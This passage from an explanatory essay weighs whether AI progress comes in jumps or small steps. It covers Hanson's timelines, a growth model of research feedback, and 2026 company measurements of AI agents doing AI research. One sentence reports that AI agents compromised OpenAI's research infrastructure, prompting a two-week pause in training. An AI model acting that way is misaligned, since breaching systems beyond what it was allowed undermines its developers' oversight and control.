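The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs since 2017. For example, one procedure for training transformers long seemed much worse than its main rival, until a 2025 study found settings that made it nearly as good. LSTMs might also improve with settings that nobody has found yet.

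The study's total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, and the difference could be due to better data or many small improvements that nobody tested. But that estimate may be about ten times too high, according to a critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The study also stops in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

Experiments like these also can't show how many ideas went into the transformer, because comparing LSTMs with finished transformers treats all of those ideas as one step. The transformer's central mechanism, attention, lets a network draw on the most relevant earlier words, and translation systems were using it by 2014. The 2017 design combined attention with several other ideas and dropped the recurrent part.

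The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM also grew after it appeared, as developers used more computation. In the experiments, the gain was about 8-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the computation that developers used in 2017, and in the hundreds for the larger amounts they used later. A single idea can therefore look like years of steady improvement. Recent transformers appear to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, because only the amount of computation has changed.

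An idea that becomes valuable only in large models is easy to miss. A researcher with a small budget might test an idea as important as the transformer, find that it helps only a little or even hurts performance, and give up on it.

### Evidence for small steps

The best evidence for small steps is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on the same hardware. By 2025, 21 successive innovations had cut the training time by a factor of 15, an average speedup of about 14% each, compounded. They affected nearly every part of the process, including the network's design, the training procedure, the precision of the arithmetic and the code.

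The contest shows that small improvements can accumulate quickly even when nobody replaces the basic method. It can't show that they matter more than big ideas, because contestants started with a transformer and so already had the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The contest also measures training time rather than computation. Faster code shortens training without reducing the number of calculations, so it wouldn't count as a compute-equivalent gain. And because the contest uses one small model, it can't show the value of ideas that help only large ones.

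The leading models have also improved without a very large jump. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It was 154 around the start of 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it to 169 in September. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it eight days later.

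Progress in 2026 was clearly faster than the earlier trend. But the last increase of 5 points equaled a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year, and it came about two months after the previous record. By the formula AI Impacts used for other technologies, that is a discontinuity of about two months, compared with more than two thousand years for the first transatlantic telegraph. An average of many benchmarks hides sudden changes in particular abilities, such as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The average also measures finished models, which combine new ideas with more computation and better data, so it supports Hanson's view of performance more than his view of ideas.

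### Hanson's forecast of a century or more

Hanson distrusted researchers who simply named a date for human-level AI. They tended to say it was 40 or 50 years away, but in surveys asking when most people would lose their jobs, they gave dates about twice as far away. If computers could do everything more cheaply, both should happen at nearly the same time. He thinks people are overconfident about anything abstract and distant because they neglect the messy details.

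In 2012, he therefore asked experienced AI researchers how far they had seen their own subfield come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. When asked in 2019 whether he still held roughly this view, he defended it and said that experienced researchers agreed general AI was not close. Bergal (2019), who had interviewed him for AI Impacts, thought these long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk.

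A few years later, after GPT-3 appeared, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and said he was "pretty sure" it would not happen within thirty years. He had learned caution from experience. In 1983 he read about impressive AI demonstrations, concluded that human-level AI must be near, and left a physics degree to spend nine years in AI research. He noticed that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950.

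The forecast looks much less likely than it did in 2019, though events have not refuted it, since nobody has built an AI that can do everything people can. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they complete some software jobs that take people a day or more. Other forecasters also underestimated progress, though less severely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the progress of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly off.

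Expert opinion has not moved steadily, though. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, many experts had pushed back their predicted dates for AGI before bringing them forward again. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools" that were disrupting the programming profession. Such swings support Hanson's suspicion that people read too much into the latest demonstration, even if the optimists turn out to be closer to the truth.

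Performance has risen without enormous jumps, much as Hanson expected. His forecast looks wrong mainly because he assumed progress would continue at the rate researchers remembered from the 1990s and 2000s. During that period, the computation used to train AI systems grew roughly in line with Moore's law, about 32-fold per decade. For notable models it has since grown about 4.1-fold a year, or over a million-fold per decade. Hanson's forecast was based on years of research and did not account for this acceleration, though one based on computation might have.

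The survey also treated progress in each subfield as separate. Vision, language and planning researchers had each done a small part of the work in their own subfield, so it seemed natural to add up the work remaining in all of them. But deep learning, and then the transformer, advanced many subfields at once. Hanson's assumption that AI is no lumpier than other fields did contribute to this error, because it gave him little reason to expect one method to spread so widely.

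Hanson's other measure is the share of world income that pays for AI. He observed that far more income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, whose share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. The share is still low. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Fortune reported from a securities filing, was $17 billion, equivalent to about 0.06% of world income. But that was up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, so the share is no longer rising very slowly. A share that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year would reach half of world income in nine years, although no industry has grown that fast for that long.

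Hanson's measure could also understate how much work AI does. A reader of *AI Architecture* objected that AI might do most of the world's farming, building and cleaning so cheaply that it earned only a small part of world income. The measure works best while AI is expensive enough that its income reflects how much work it does.

In *Robin Hanson*, an Info-Tech Research Group interview ten years after his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future the book describes will be "put off for longer than I had hoped". The book is about emulations, which are computer copies of individual human brains, and he still sees a substantial chance that these will be the first human-level AI. He also said that language models could still develop into a vast range of things. His remark about delay concerns emulations and is not a new forecast for AI in general.

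## What changes when AI does the research

Hanson's forecast assumed that people would keep doing AI research. People did the research in every earlier field, and steady progress usually required more and more of them. If AI systems can do research on AI, a company could add researchers as fast as it can add computers or make its software more efficient. This is the best argument that AI will break with the historical pattern, though automating the research would not by itself make progress accelerate.

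### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the growth of various industries, products and firms with the research behind it. Everywhere they looked, research effort was rising substantially while research productivity, the growth that a given amount of effort produces, was falling sharply.

Their best-known example is Moore's law. Keeping chip density doubling about every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The burden of knowledge may be part of the reason, and people also tend to solve the easier problems first.

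Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short post on an economics site, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense as they were, so the latest doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did. On this view, it's unsurprising that the latest doubling takes 25 times as many people (the post's figure). The objection to the wording is fair, but a forecaster still needs to know how much extra effort each doubling will take.

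### A model of research feedback

Economists often describe the relationship with a simple formula. Let *A* be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and *S* the research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures the returns to effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make the technology grow twice as fast. It is probably lower in practice, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, a technology that is four times as good grows half as fast for the same effort.

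When people do all the research, *A* grows at a constant rate only if *S*^*λ* rises as fast as *A*^*β*, so growth in *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth in *S*. For chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. If density doubled every two years for 42 years, it doubled 21 times, so *λ*/*β* is about 5.

If AI does all the research, an improvement that halves the computation each AI researcher needs lets a company run twice as many of them on the same machines, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), and each doubling of *A* multiplies it by 2^(*λ* − *β*). Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows if *λ* is smaller, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

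The difference is enormous, even if the first doubling takes a year in every case:

| Time taken | *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 12 months | 23 years |
| All ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

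In the accelerating case, the doubling times never add up to more than 41 months, however many there are. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it would make *A* infinite after 41 months, which can't happen. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea of such growth through AI self-improvement to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. They expect frictions to slow it long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when they would take effect in AI research.

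Published estimates of *λ*/*β* for software fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a median of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The median implies acceleration, but the low end of the range implies a fairly rapid slowdown.

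One reason for the uncertainty is that nobody knows what to count as research effort. Genewein and colleagues report estimates that algorithms become three to six times more efficient each year. Suppose that experiments drive this progress, and that the computation used for them has grown fourfold a year, as it has for the largest training runs. Then *λ*/*β* is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.8, on the lower estimate and about 1.3 on the higher one. If progress depends instead on the number of researchers, and that number has grown by, say, 50% a year, the same estimates give 2.7 and 4.4.

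### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that a company can get more research done just by running more AI researchers, but those researchers also need computers for their experiments. Many of these experiments have to be large, because some algorithmic gains hardly show up in small AI models.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests how scarce computation is. Security restrictions led researchers to give 59.2% less computing capacity to one kind of training on Astra-class models within a week. Experiments on other models offset about 85% of that drop, according to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, so more computers would have helped them more than many more ideas to test.

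AI can also speed up some sources of progress more easily than others. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 each year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and effective compute about 34-fold, but chip factories and power stations would still take years to build.

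Tasks that resist automation are a more general problem. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI made writing 100 times faster but did nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. If AI does a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

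1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*).

If AI did half the work (*a* = 0.5) 100 times faster (*k* = 100), the whole project would go 1.98 times faster. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the project would go only ten times faster.

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, cited in The Gradient, argue that automating most research tasks affects growth very differently from automating all of them. As long as some essential tasks still need people, the number of people eventually limits the pace. Matt Clancy, another economist, compares invention to a class project in which the teacher won't let anyone leave until everyone has finished.

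This argument is strong if the automated share of research stays fixed, but weaker if that share keeps rising. Increasing it from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from ten times to a hundred times. The Gradient's example of a remaining task is moving liquids between test tubes, which matters in biology but not in software research. For AI, the difficult part may be deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August.

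Some tests also take time no matter how clever the researcher is. Developers have to try a new training method in a full-sized run before relying on it, and they have to test robots in real buildings. Safety checks add delays too. In July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Automating research could make such pauses more common, because companies would have to check the work of more capable agents.

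### What the companies have measured

OpenAI announced in its September report that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

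If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI's research effort would have been about four times that of its staff alone. With *λ* at 0.5, that would double the rate of progress. But this estimate counts running time, and an agent can spend hours on work that nobody uses. The number of experiments per researcher was also at a record high, but researchers had much more computation than in 2025. OpenAI said that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures.

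Success on real tasks is more informative. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring jobs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

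These success rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. The mix of tasks changed during the year, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Even if they delegated everything and checking took no time, an AI that completed 46% of the work would make the whole job at most 1.85 times faster.

Google was more cautious about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google found that AI was automating some parts of the process but that people were still involved.

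A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker condition than AI doing the whole job. The two statements could both be true if AI saved Google's researchers much work while computation or human decisions still set the overall pace. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster launch schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them more quickly. Where the two statements do conflict, a report that assessed the question is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview.

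The best evidence of a real speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. But METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on clearly defined tasks may also be a poor guide to progress in research where nobody has yet defined the problem.

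Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested that kind of research more directly. They asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved only 15% of its gains, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. This early result covers a single technique, so it can't show how AI would do across the field, but it suggests that agents are much better at carrying out research than at coming up with the ideas.

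That gap may be closing. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

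None of these results shows whether *λ* is greater than *β*. A company that suddenly gains thousands of AI researchers will speed up in either case, so one year of faster progress is not enough to settle the question. If *λ* is smaller, however, the benefit will fade as ideas get harder to find. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to see whether each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the one before, after allowing for growth in computation and human staff.

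### Computers that designed computers

Experts disagree about whether any of this is new. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It notes that some observers expect automated AI research to bring rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change there as a series of steps. In 2021 Anthropic's staff wrote code and documents much as people at any other technology company did. Later they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then began using agents that could write whole files.

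Chip design went through a similar change. In 1970, Federico Faggin and his colleagues drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor, which had about 2,300 transistors, by hand. Engineers later wrote programs to arrange the components and check the circuits, and nobody could now lay out a chip with billions of transistors without them. Each generation of chips made faster computers, which helped engineers design the next generation. A technology has therefore contributed to its own improvement for decades before without causing runaway progress.

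This precedent weakens the claim that feedback from a technology to its own research is new, but it is weaker evidence that such feedback must always be mild. In the model, a *λ*/*β* of about 5 implies that chip progress would have accelerated if computers had done all the research. That ratio is based on an 18-fold rise in researchers and doesn't count the help they got from better software, so the true ratio is probably lower. Even if that software had made each researcher ten times as productive, research effort would have risen 180-fold and the ratio would still be about 2.8.

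The model predicts that progress in chips would accelerate only if computers could do every part of the research, and they could not. Engineers had to decide what to build, physicists had to find ways to make transistors smaller, and companies had to build chip factories. Research on AI software doesn't need a new factory for each idea, so AI could take over more of the process.

AI is also taking over AI research much faster than automation took over chip design. Anthropic estimates that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if the true share is half that, an increase of this size would have taken years in chip design. Most of the remaining work needs people,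 as it did in chip design, and in the model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI can do that work too.
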